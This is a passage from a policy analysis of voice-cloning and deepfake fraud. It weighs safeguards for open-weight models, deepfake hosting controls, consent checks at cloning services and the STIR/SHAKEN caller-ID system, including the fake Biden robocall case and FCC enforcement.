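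Filtering would fail here because of the same weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found. A filtered language model could still use an abstract included in its prompt, and a cloning model uses the grandson's recording in the same way.

A developer can instead release the model without the part that takes in new voices, as Kyutai, Mistral AI and Microsoft have done. Someone who wanted to restore cloning would then have to train a replacement. That may not be very difficult, and a developer could find out by paying an outside team to attempt it before release.

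### Releasing a model in stages

Such tests are rare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning it for harmful purposes before release to see what an attacker could achieve. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed the model in July 2025 for extra safety testing. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models and released it. Hundreds of versions without the safeguards followed. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

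OpenAI's marginal-risk judgement may well have been correct, but it shares the weakness of any judgement that considers one release at a time.

A staged release gives the developer more evidence before it decides whether to publish the whole model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible sequence in which the developer first runs the model on its own servers and watches how people use it, then lets customers fine-tune it there, then publishes some of its layers, and finally publishes the rest. At any stage before the last, the developer can still add a safeguard or stop.

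The stage with divided layers is the least developed. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct the private layers, and little is known about how the difficulty depends on the model's size and where the developer divides it. Communication between the user's computer and the server also causes delay. A voice model that works in 80-millisecond frames, as Voxtral TTS does, would have to contact the server at least 12 times per second of speech.

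The simpler stages would suit voice models well. A company that offered voice cloning as a hosted service for six months before releasing the weights could see whether customers were uploading recordings of strangers, and change its plans if they were. This helps only if the company is willing to cancel the open release, and it protects the public only until a competitor publishes an equivalent model.

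Özcan and colleagues want common standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models. A company would have to show that it could control the risks before it published the weights. A capability threshold would be hard to set for voice cloning, because a model with 100 million parameters that runs on a laptop is already good enough to worry about.

#### What the law requires

Developers of open-weight models have few legal obligations, and most of these concern large general-purpose models. When Özcan and colleagues surveyed the rules in July 2025, the European Union had gone furthest. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models whether their weights are open or closed, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code concentrates on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to people who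 build on the model. Mistral AI had reportedly committed to the code. A small model that only produces speech may fall outside rules written for general-purpose AI.

In July 2025, the United States had no enforceable federal rules specifically for open-weight models. President Trump had rescinded President Biden's order on safety standards and reporting that January, which left a voluntary framework from the standards agency NIST. In 2026, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that they were still waiting for concrete federal action, even on widely supported ideas such as transparency and auditing.

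Some American states have acted on their own. Kamachee and colleagues report that an Arkansas law of April 2025 lets the attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". The provision covers images, so it wouldn't help the grandmother who received a call in a cloned voice.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. In July 2025, Britain had no law specific to open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues expected an AI bill that year, which would probably mirror parts of the EU's AI Act.

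### Controls at the sites people use

Many people who misuse models use only versions that others have trained or modified, which they find on sites that also explain how to use them. The best evidence on whether controls at such sites work comes from sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people.

Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. They searched for the models' names on six Reddit forums, on Civitai (the main site for sharing models specialised in sexual content) and on an archive of Civitai's models. They then calculated each family's share of the ordinary results and of the sexual results.

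| Model family | Reddit: ordinary / sexual | Models on Civitai and archive: ordinary / sexual | Videos on Civitai: ordinary / sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 16% / 40% | 41% / 62% | 91% / 94% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24% / 46% | 9% / 8% | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 9% / 6% | 24% / 16% | 3% / 5% |
| The other seven | 52% / 8% | 26% / 14% | 6% / 1% |

The market is clearly concentrated. Two model families accounted for about 86% of the sexual results on Reddit, and Wan alone accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai. Wan also accounted for 91% of the ordinary videos on Civitai, so its share of the sexual ones mostly reflects its general popularity. The Reddit figures are better evidence that people preferred Wan for sexual content. Both sets of figures are counts of search results, and they include sexual videos of people who don't exist or who consented.

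Concentration also doesn't show that a control would work. Spam sellers depended on a few domain registrars, but could replace one cheaply. If Alibaba had filtered Wan's training data more thoroughly, some users might have given up and others moved to HunyuanVideo. Alibaba reported some filtering of sexual material in less than a paragraph, and Kamachee and colleagues could not establish what Alibaba had removed. They wrote to all ten developers and received one short reply.

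#### What happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stable Diffusion, an earlier image model, comes closer to a test. The company Stability AI released version 1.0 in August 2022 after training it on loosely filtered web images, including sexual ones. It filtered out adult content before training version 2.0, which it released that November. Kamachee and colleagues later compared the two generations on Civitai.

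| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x |
|---|---|---|
| Image results for three sexual search terms | At least 179,345 | 128 |
| Models for sexual content | 37,075 | 186 |
| Sexual models for each ordinary model | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The 1,401-fold gap in the first row greatly overstates the effect of filtering, because people hardly used version 2 for anything. The ratios in the last row imply that Civitai had about 76,000 ordinary models for version 1 and about 930 for version 2. The ratio of sexual to ordinary models was about two and a half times lower for version 2 than for version 1.

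Filtering may have driven people away. Reddit users complained that version 2.0 couldn't produce sexual images, and one said that people had abandoned it for this reason. If so, the filter partly explains the low overall use. However, users also complained that it was poor at celebrities and artists, so the lack of sexual content was not its only drawback.

More importantly, people who rejected version 2.0 could keep using version 1. The comparison shows that filtering made one model less attractive for misuse, but it can't show that the total number of sexual deepfakes fell. Stability AI would probably have achieved more by filtering the first version, when users had no comparable open model to go back to.

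#### Payment pressure on Civitai

Civitai changed its rules under pressure from payment companies. In May 2025 it lost its card processor and could no longer sell memberships or the site currency people spend to generate images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That same week it banned all models and images of real people. Civitai said in its notice, *Removal of Real-Person Likeness Content* (2025), that it had to do this to continue talks with specialist payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new regulations in the United States and Europe.

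A site that sells subscriptions needs a stable account for taking card payments, just as the spam sellers did. Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, later restricted sexual material and models of celebrities under the same pressure from payment processors. Creators of such models were running out of easy places to host them, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

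The ban covered every depiction of a real person, including innocent ones, so honest users lost their models too. It also moved some of the misuse to another site, which is why a ban works much better if other sites enforce their rules as well. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised an archive of the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content without consent, but Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

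#### Consent checks at voice-cloning services

A voice-cloning service has more control than a download site, because the company runs the model and can see what each customer does. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of six services. Four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning, according to its summary, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*

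The testers used existing audio of a colleague. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). The other two services, Descript and Resemble AI, did slightly better, but their safeguards were also fallible. Descript asked for a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement, which Consumer Reports found a user could easily get round. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) notes that the four weaker services let the testers make clones from publicly accessible audio.

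Consumer Reports told a US Senate subcommittee that many of the services neither asked customers to read a consent script nor collected information identifying them. Doing both would cost little. A script makes it harder to clone a stranger's voice from a voicemail greeting, and a verified name gives investigators a lead. But someone with ALS who can no longer speak can't read a script, so a service would need another way to verify whose voice it is.

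These results show that a company can keep its weights private and still provide little protection. Kamachee and colleagues note a more extreme example from January 2026, when users of xAI's Grok, a closed model, generated up to 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. The results for the six products are from early 2025, and the companies may have changed their checks since. They also don't show how many fraudsters used the services.

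#### Who gives up when a tool is harder to find?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get round them. Their main comparison is with online piracy, where one review found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. They also point out that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, who may not have the patience or skill to look further.

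This is plausible for deepfakes, but the piracy figures are only indirect support. Someone who can't find a free film can easily buy it, but there is no lawful substitute for a fake sexual image of a classmate. Someone who wants one may give up or keep looking, and neither the piracy figures nor the search counts from Civitai can show which is more common.

Professional fraudsters have much more reason to keep looking. Suppose consent checks and missing downloads cost a gang £500 in extra work before it has a cloning model running. Over the 100,000 calls in the earlier example, that is half a penny a call, compared with the £1 each call brings in. The same extra work might stop someone who wants to trick a single relative and has never installed an AI model. Hosting controls are therefore likely to prevent some amateur fraud but have little effect on gangs. How much money they would save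 depends on how losses divide between amateurs and gangs, which the fraud statistics don't record.

### The dispute over restriction

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are still worthwhile after another company has published an unsafe model. The common objection that it is too late, they say, treats every user as equally determined. They add that early decisions have lasting effects. The image dataset LAION-5B appeared in March 2022, and in December 2023 researchers found that it contained child sexual abuse material. Its makers published a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still commonly use models trained on the original.

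Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want much stronger restrictions. They have proposed a policy of nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, to keep terrorists from getting AI that could cause a catastrophe. The policy would involve tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into models.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that the danger is real but thinks this strategy would fail. She argues that a government can watch the most advanced systems by concentrating on the few companies with enormous computing clusters. Keeping a fixed capability out of the wrong hands is harder because the cost of achieving it keeps falling, so the policy becomes more invasive and less effective over time. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year,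 until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

Cloning a voice well enough to convince a grandmother over the telephone is a fixed capability of this kind.

Toner proposes instead that defenders prepare during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between when people can foresee a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. Better forecasts make the buffer start earlier, and a limited delay in open releases makes it end later. Toner supports both, so she accepts some restrictions.

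Suppose a new voice model would add £2 million a month to fraud losses, and banks need six months to build a check that would halve that increase. The table shows how delay and preparation work together over the two years from the day the developer could first publish the model.

| Release | Banks start work | Added losses over two years |
|---|---|---|
| At once | On release | £30 million |
| After six months | On release | £24 million |
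| After six months | At once | £18 million |
| After six months, but a rival publishes an equivalent after two | At once | £26 million |

Delay alone saves £6 million, or £12 million if the banks use the time to prepare. Most of that benefit disappears if a rival releases early. The calculation leaves out what honest users lose while they wait, which could be substantial for people who need the model in order to speak.

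In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan give more weight to the burden that release restrictions place on companies and users who have done nothing wrong. They argue that because open models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, a government that wanted lasting protection would have to keep adding controls, including limits on open-weight models and licences for new releases. They compare this with the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible. Courts and officials eventually reversed those restrictions.

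Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. A defence spread across many organisations doesn't fail when one developer publishes its weights, whereas nonproliferation could fail after a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper. They concede that restricting access may help in the short run, and that resilience is also difficult because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. They think the US government has done badly at all three.

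If banks and governments will not prepare, a delay only postpones the harm, but relying on resilience would also be a mistake. Toner also acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. Bernardi and colleagues, who also argue for adaptation, describe it as a complement to controls on models.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Kamachee and colleagues regard powerful open-weight models as probably inevitable and don't propose banning them, while Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all see some value in a short delay. They differ mostly in the kind of misuse they have in mind. Adding delay or effort makes more sense against a teenager acting on impulse than against a terrorist group or a fraud gang, which will put up with a few months' wait or a few days' work.

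It is too late to delay the spread of voice cloning itself, because open models can already do it. A delay could still be useful for a capability they don't yet have, such as holding a long and persuasive telephone conversation in a cloned voice without a human operator. That would make each fraudulent call much cheaper. A developer that found its unreleased model could do this well would have good reason to offer the model only as a service at first and to warn banks and telephone companies before the capability spread.

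## Authenticating the calling number with STIR/SHAKEN

Fraudsters will still have working copies of voice-cloning software whatever developers do, so the next place to stop them is the telephone call. A clone of a grandson's voice is most convincing when his own number appears on his grandmother's phone. American telephone networks have long made it easy to display a false number, which is called spoofing. Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves (2024), in *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*, explain that the North American network consists of more than 1,000 companies and that most calls cross several of them. Each company passed on whatever number the caller claimed, and its records showed only which company had sent it the call.

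STIR/SHAKEN is the American attempt to fix this. Telephone companies digitally sign the caller ID of calls that travel over internet-protocol networks, and the receiving company checks the signature. Congress required the system in the TRACED Act of 2019. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, set a deadline of 30 June 2021, with extra time for some companies. STIR is the set of technical standards for signing calls, and SHAKEN is the set for how telephone companies apply that method.

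### One call, from signature to check

The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) and *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describe what should happen when the grandson calls his grandmother from his own mobile phone.

1. His telephone company considers what it knows about him and his number, and chooses an attestation level, which is a grade of A, B or C.
2. The company puts the number, the grade and its own name into a small block of data called a token. It signs the token with a private key, a secret code that only the company holds.
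3. The token travels with the message that sets up the call, through any companies in between. With it goes the address of the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature.
4. The grandmother's company checks the signature against the signing company's certificate. If anyone has altered the number or the grade on the way, the check fails.
5. Her company decides whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it. It usually weighs the grade together with other evidence, such as how many calls the number has been making.

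The grades have fixed criteria.

| Grade | What the signing company asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call onto the network, can identify the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | The grandson rings from the number his company gave him |
| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number | An office places calls through one company and displays a number it got from another |
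| C (gateway) | It doesn't know who made the call, or can't meet the criteria for A or B | A call enters the United States from abroad |

An attestation of B or C doesn't mean the number is false. The office in the table may be entitled to display its number, and businesses often lawfully show their main number on calls from other lines.

### What an A proves

A valid signature proves which company chose the grade and that nobody has changed the number since, but not that the company chose carefully. An A from a careful company means that it knows its customer and that the customer has a right to the number. This helps against a fraudster who displays the grandson's number, because a careful company would not give that call an A.

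An A attestation doesn't show that the customer is honest, or that the voice is human or genuine. A fraudster who rents a number under a verifiable name qualifies for an A on every call, even when using a cloned voice. Prasad and colleagues compare the signature to a postmark, which records where a letter entered the post. The FCC (2025) also acknowledges that people often can't tell from authentication who is calling. The grandmother would see an unfamiliar number, but the fraudster can use her grandson's voice to say he has lost his phone and borrowed another.

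Even a perfect version of STIR/SHAKEN would therefore take away only one of a fraudster's means of deception, the faked calling number. Fraudsters could also avoid the system altogether by calling through a messaging app.

### Who can sign calls

The grandmother's telephone company needs a reason to trust a certificate from a company it has never dealt with. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the rules. A policy administrator, currently iconectiv, vets telephone companies and gives a credential to each one it approves. The approved company then presents the credential to one of 11 certification authorities, which issues the certificate. Certificates expire, so a company that loses its credential will eventually be unable to sign calls.

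Qualifying isn't hard. According to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025), a company generally needs a current revenue form on file, an industry identification number and an entry in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where companies describe how they prevent illegal calls. STI-GA charges between $450 and $97,500 for 2026, depending mostly on the company's size.

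By the end of 2025, more than 1,900 companies were taking part. Over 550 had joined that year, after the FCC ordered companies to sign calls with their own certificates rather than another company's. A company may still pay a contractor to do the technical work, but it must choose the grades itself. Each signature therefore names the company that vouched for the call.

Companies rarely lose their credentials for vouching for calls improperly. In 2025 the administrator revoked the credentials of 99 companies for unpaid fees and 99 for missing revenue data. It later reinstated some. STI-GA told the FCC that, apart from such cases, it had never permanently revoked a credential on its own initiative. It had revoked some in response to FCC enforcement, and it reported that other companies had corrected their grading after complaints. The FCC proposed stricter oversight in May 2026.

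### The grades on unwanted calls

Prasad and colleagues studied how robocallers, who place automated calls in bulk, responded to the new system. They used two honeypots, which are sets of telephone numbers used only to attract and record unwanted calls. The Robocall Observatory, an academic honeypot, received about 10 million calls between April 2019 and May 2024. When it answered, it said only "Hello". RRAPTOR, a commercial honeypot, played recorded prompts to keep the caller talking. This table shows the grades on the calls the two honeypots received from January to May 2024.

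| | RRAPTOR | Robocall Observatory |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 948,775 | About 350,000 |
| A | 44.3% | 51.2% |
| B | 12.8% | About 14% |
| C | 24.5% | About 14% |
| Unsigned | 18.4% | 20.7% |

The most common grade in both was A. At the Observatory, the share of unwanted calls with any signature rose from about 60% in November 2021 to about 80% in May 2024. Some increase was inevitable as more telephone companies began signing calls. But if the grades had separated good callers from bad ones, most of these calls would have carried a B or C, or no signature. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the remaining robocallers have adapted to the system.

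The 44.3% is not an error rate, because the honeypots also received wrong-number calls, lawful telemarketing and reminders meant for people who used to have the number, and many of those calls deserved an A. The figures also don't cover the grandmother's case well. A gang that imitates relatives' voices to deceive selected people has no reason to call a honeypot, so nobody knows what grades such calls usually receive.

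Robocalls to the Observatory fell by between 25% and 50% over the five years, but Prasad and colleagues could not attribute the decline to any single cause. STIR/SHAKEN began during this period, but regulators were also tracing calls faster and taking action against more of the companies that carried them. The decline was uneven, and a straight line through the monthly totals accounts for only about 23% of their variation. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission hardly fell.

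Other counts don't show the same decline. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) puts the total for the first ten months of 2025 at 44.5 billion, just under 2% more than a year earlier, although October's monthly total was the lowest since December 2023. YouMail sells a call-blocking app and counts calls differently, so both counts may be right. Robocallers may also have learned to avoid some of the honeypot's phone numbers.

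The FCC reports to Congress every three years on how well the system works. According to the FCC (2024), it found in 2022 that STIR/SHAKEN was effective as designed, provided that companies applied it properly. In its second report, in 2025, the FCC credited the system with discouraging spoofing, helping investigators trace calls and supplying information to the software that blocks and labels calls. It also acknowledged that companies were giving improper grades, which can make that software block or label the wrong calls. In May 2026, Commissioner Olivia Trusty described "uneven results" after roughly five years, in a statement published by the FCC (2026).

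The latest figures come from TransNexus and TNS, which sell call-security products and so benefit when telephone companies worry about bad calls. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) covers calls that reached hundreds of telephone companies using its software. Of these, 54.8% still had a signature on arrival, the highest share TransNexus had seen. The share was 38.0% eleven months earlier, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). In August 2026, 33.8% of calls arrived with an A. Robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% of calls with a B and 7.8% of calls with a C.

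TNS (2026) reports that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls in the first half of 2026 carried an A-level attestation. TNS also tagged as unwanted 10% to 12% of the calls that passed the signature check.

### How much should an A reassure anyone?

Suppose the grandmother's telephone company thinks there is a 25% chance that an incoming call is a robocall, and then sees that the call has an A attestation. How much the company should lower that estimate depends on how often robocalls get an A compared with ordinary calls.

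For robocalls, RRAPTOR's figure is 44.3%. For ordinary calls, a favourable figure comes from TNS (2026), which found that 85% of the calls between seven of the largest American carriers in 2025 had signatures. As GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) makes clear, 93% of those signed calls had an A. That is 79% of all the calls (0.85 × 0.93). The company's new estimate is then:

chance of a robocall = (0.25 × 0.443) ÷ (0.25 × 0.443 + 0.75 × 0.79) ≈ 0.16

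If 250 of 1,000 calls are robocalls, an A-level attestation lowers the probability that a call is a robocall from 25% to about 16%. The same arithmetic gives the probabilities for the other calls.

| What arrives | Robocalls | Ordinary calls | Chance that the call is a robocall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 111 | 593 | 16% |
| B or C | 93 | 45 | 68% |
| No signature | 46 | 112 | 29% |

A missing signature barely changes the estimate, because ordinary calls lose their signatures almost as often. A low grade seems much stronger evidence than a high one. But a company that blocked every call with a B or C would also block honest callers. Convo, which relays video calls for Deaf people, told the FCC it was concerned that its users' calls might receive a C and that telephone companies might then block them.

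These results are rough because the robocall figures are from early 2024, while the ordinary ones are from 2025 and cover only calls between seven large carriers. The 79% is close to a best case for ordinary calls, and the carriers' traffic also included some robocalls. If only 33.8% of ordinary calls had an A, the same share as among calls that reached TransNexus's customers, an A would slightly *raise* the suspicion under the formula, to 30%.

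A fairer comparison uses one sample for both kinds of call. In TransNexus's August figures, robocalls were 3.2% of all calls but 1.6% of calls with an A, so an A roughly halved the odds. A 25% suspicion would therefore fall to about 14% with an A, and it would rise to about 46% with a C. These figures exaggerate how informative the grades are if TransNexus's software uses them to help identify robocalls. Still, both calculations suggest that an A is weak evidence.

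The grade is better at detecting false numbers, which is what its designers intended it to do. If 17% of spoofed calls have an A, as TNS reports, an A would reduce the probability that a call is spoofed from 25% to about 7%. More worryingly, the American Bankers Association looked at 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. It didn't separate the two grades, so its finding doesn't directly contradict TNS's.

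Better grading could make an A much more useful. If only 5% of robocalls received an A, the grade would cut the suspicion that a call is a robocall from 25% to 2%. A telephone company can already learn more from an A by checking which company gave it. TransNexus ranked signing companies by the share of their signed calls that were robocalls, and in August 2026 the worst ten gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. An A from one of them deserves little weight. ZipDX, a telephone company, urged the FCC to encourage receiving companies to rely on the signer's record in this way.

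### Why the grades are unreliable

Many calls arrive without their signatures because parts of the American network still use equipment that predates internet calling. Crossing one of these segments permanently removes a call's signature, even if every other company on the route has modern equipment. Congress exempted these older segments from the signing requirement. When the FCC asked for views on how well STIR/SHAKEN works, eight of the 13 respondents mentioned this gap, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

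TransNexus suspects that some companies deliberately send calls through older equipment to hide who signed them. Fewer calls were arriving with signatures at the time even though more companies were signing, which fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it, since honest companies also use these routes. The share of calls arriving with signatures recovered to 54.8% by August 2026, which suggests that the problem isn't steadily getting worse.

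Small telephone companies account for much of the gap. In 2025 only 17.5% of the traffic between them was signed, compared with 85% between the largest carriers. TNS puts the signed share of traffic between small companies at about 20% for the first half of 2026. Legal exemptions explain little of this. The extension for companies with up to 100,000 lines ended in June 2023, and in late 2025 the FCC found that only 105 companies, about 1% of those in its database, claimed in their filings that they couldn't obtain a credential. The larger obstacle is the cost of replacing old equipment. As a result, legitimate calls from a small town may arrive unsigned, and robocallers can hide among them.

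Generous grading is a different problem, because the signature arrives but the grade is too high. The technical standard lets each company decide what counts as a customer's right to a number. That right is easy to judge if the company issued the number itself. It is harder to judge if the customer got the number elsewhere, or if the company sells its service to a reseller and never deals with the person making the call. The company also has an incentive to grade generously, because an A makes its paying customers' calls less likely to be blocked, while the harm from a bad call falls on the person who answers.

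Invalid numbers provide a simple test of grading, since nobody can have the right to call from a number that isn't in use. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while other companies gave an A to 57% of theirs. For the first half of 2026, TNS reports that about 1.6% of all calls from invalid numbers got an A. If TNS counted the same way both times, grading improved a great deal.

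Even perfect grading wouldn't stop robocallers who obtain real numbers. Prasad and colleagues note that robocallers increasingly use legitimate numbers for bulk calls, which their telephone companies then authenticate. Proving that a number is real also doesn't help much when callers constantly change numbers. RRAPTOR's 948,775 calls came from 544,129 different numbers, an average of fewer than two calls each. A list of every number that people had reported to the Federal Trade Commission would have blocked at most 12.1% of those calls.

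Some gangs use SIM boxes, machines that place calls through many mobile SIM cards, so that a call from abroad appears to come from a local mobile. TNS estimates that SIM boxes were used for at least 15% of the calls it tagged as spam in 2025. Other gangs hack legitimate businesses' calling systems. The Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspected illegal calls to their source, found about 45 cases in 2025 in which a spoofed call with an A-level attestation came from a hacked calling platform, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*.

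A signature can help investigators even when it carries a wrong A grade, because it names the company that signed the call. In 65% of the group's traces that year, the company where the call originated had signed it.

### The fake Biden call of January 2024

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters in the state received 9,581 calls in a clone of President Biden's voice. The recording told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that Kramer admitted writing the script, hiring an acquaintance to clone the voice and choosing which number to display. Making the clone took publicly available software and $150, according to an FCC commissioner's statement (2024).

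The displayed number belonged to the household of a former state party chair who was running a campaign for Democrats to write in Biden's name on the ballot. Showing that number made the message more believable, and the family knew nothing about it.

To place the calls, Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which used Life Corporation, a customer of the telephone company Lingo Telecom. Lingo put 3,978 of the calls onto the network and gave each an A-level attestation.

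The FCC's *Order* (2024) sets out Lingo's reasons. Life had been a customer for 16 years, and Lingo had researched its background. Life had also certified that it would identify its own customers and that it had verified their links to the numbers they used. Lingo relied on Life's certification and did not check for itself whether Life's customers could use the number. Lingo knew its direct customer but had not established anyone's right to the number, so the calls deserved a B at most by the usual criteria.

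The FCC argued that the A-level attestation made other telephone companies less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious. That is probably true, but it's unclear how many calls those companies would have stopped if the attestation had been B-level. Many lawful calls have B-level attestation, so a company would still have needed another reason to intervene, and attestation at any level doesn't indicate whether a voice is fake.

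The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo. In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million, about $250 for each call it had signed, and agreed to a plan for checking the grades it gives calls. The following month the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, as Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) reports.

Both cases depended on the false number. The FCC pursued Lingo for grading the number wrongly and Kramer under a law against deceptive caller ID, and accused neither of breaking the separate federal restrictions on robocalls. If Kramer had rented a number and displayed that instead, Lingo could have verified it and correctly given a call with the same recording an A. The FCC would then have needed a different law to punish either of them.

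## Making telephone companies answer for the calls they carry

A signature on a call identifies the telephone company that vouched for it, which helps only if that company faces consequences for illegal calls. American regulators trace illegal calls, require telephone companies to check whom they do business with, and cut off companies that break the rules. These measures don't depend on how the caller produced the voice, so they apply to a call in a grandson's cloned voice as much as to a recorded sales pitch.

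### Following a call back to its source

Traceback means following an illegal call back through each company that carried it to find where it entered the network. Investigators usually have to ask one company at a time. If the grandmother reports a fraudulent call, her telephone company can name the company that delivered it, which can name the one before, and so on until a company names a customer. If the call's signature is still attached when it arrives, investigators can skip some of these steps.

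The Industry Traceback Group coordinates these requests, and the FCC requires every telephone company to answer within 24 hours. Prasad and colleagues say the group handles more than 300 requests a month, and that tracing a single call can still take several days. Americans received more than 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts in 2025, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Strengthen 'Know Your Upstream Provider'* (2026). Investigators can trace only a tiny sample of these, so it makes sense to pick calls that represent thousands of others. They may never notice a gang that calls a few hundred carefully chosen grandmothers, even though its calls leave the same records.

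A telephone company that ignores requests to trace robocalls can lose its connection to the network. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCC banned eight companies for this and gave all other companies two days to stop accepting their calls.

### Checking customers and other carriers

Telephone companies also have duties before anyone complains. A company that puts calls onto the network must know its customers and take effective measures to stop them from placing illegal calls. Companies further along the route rarely deal with the caller. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that their upstream provider, the company that hands them calls, isn't sending them a high volume of illegal traffic. In its *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), the FCC explains that it has so far let each company decide how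 to do this.

The Robocall Mitigation Database gives the FCC a way to enforce these duties. Every telephone company must file an entry that states whether it has adopted STIR/SHAKEN, describes its plan for preventing illegal calls and commits it to answering traceback requests on time. The database held over 11,000 entries in July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Companies may accept calls directly only from companies with an entry, so the FCC can cut a company off by removing its entry, without having to collect a fine.

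Many removals have been for defective paperwork. In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct their entries or explain why they should stay. In August 2025 it removed a first group of 185, all of which had appeared in at least one traceback, and later that month it removed more than 1,200 of the 2,411. In September 2025 it removed another 14 companies for failing to correct their entries (FCC, 2026). These totals are a poor measure of how many illegal calls stopped, because the state of a company's paperwork doesn't reliably show whether it carries fraudulent calls.

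Removing a company for the calls it carries can take much longer. In September 2025, the FCC notified a company called Belthrough of suspected illegal traffic, but it didn't order the company's removal until March 2026. In the meantime, Belthrough kept transmitting suspected illegal calls from people posing as internet companies, banks and border officials, according to Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026).

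In 2025 the Industry Traceback Group traced several calls impersonating Walmart to SK Teleco. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Cuts SK Teleco's Access to U.S. Voice Networks* reports that the FCC eventually cut the company off for failing to respond to investigations. Other carriers could have stopped taking its calls sooner. The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, told the FCC that numerous tracebacks had alerted these carriers and that they had kept taking the calls. Carriers earn money from traffic, so they have a reason to wait until the FCC orders them to stop.

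### Did enforcement stop the robocalls?

The most informative evidence comes from Project Point of No Entry, in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against companies that let illegal calls into the American network. Prasad and colleagues compared the calls that prompted these actions with those that reached their honeypots. They grouped the calls into campaigns, sets of calls that play the same recorded message.

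By one estimate, about 99% of the campaigns named in the FTC's actions stopped, but those campaigns accounted for only 5.5% of the robocalls examined at the Robocall Observatory (19,735 of 360,723). That is still a good result for 31 actions and 1,353 tracebacks.

The actions also came late. Of the 101 FTC campaigns that reached the Observatory, 96 reached it before the first call in the FTC's data, by an average of 387 days. The full delay was longer, because the FTC still had to act after that call. The other five campaigns appeared in the FTC's data first and are not included in the average.

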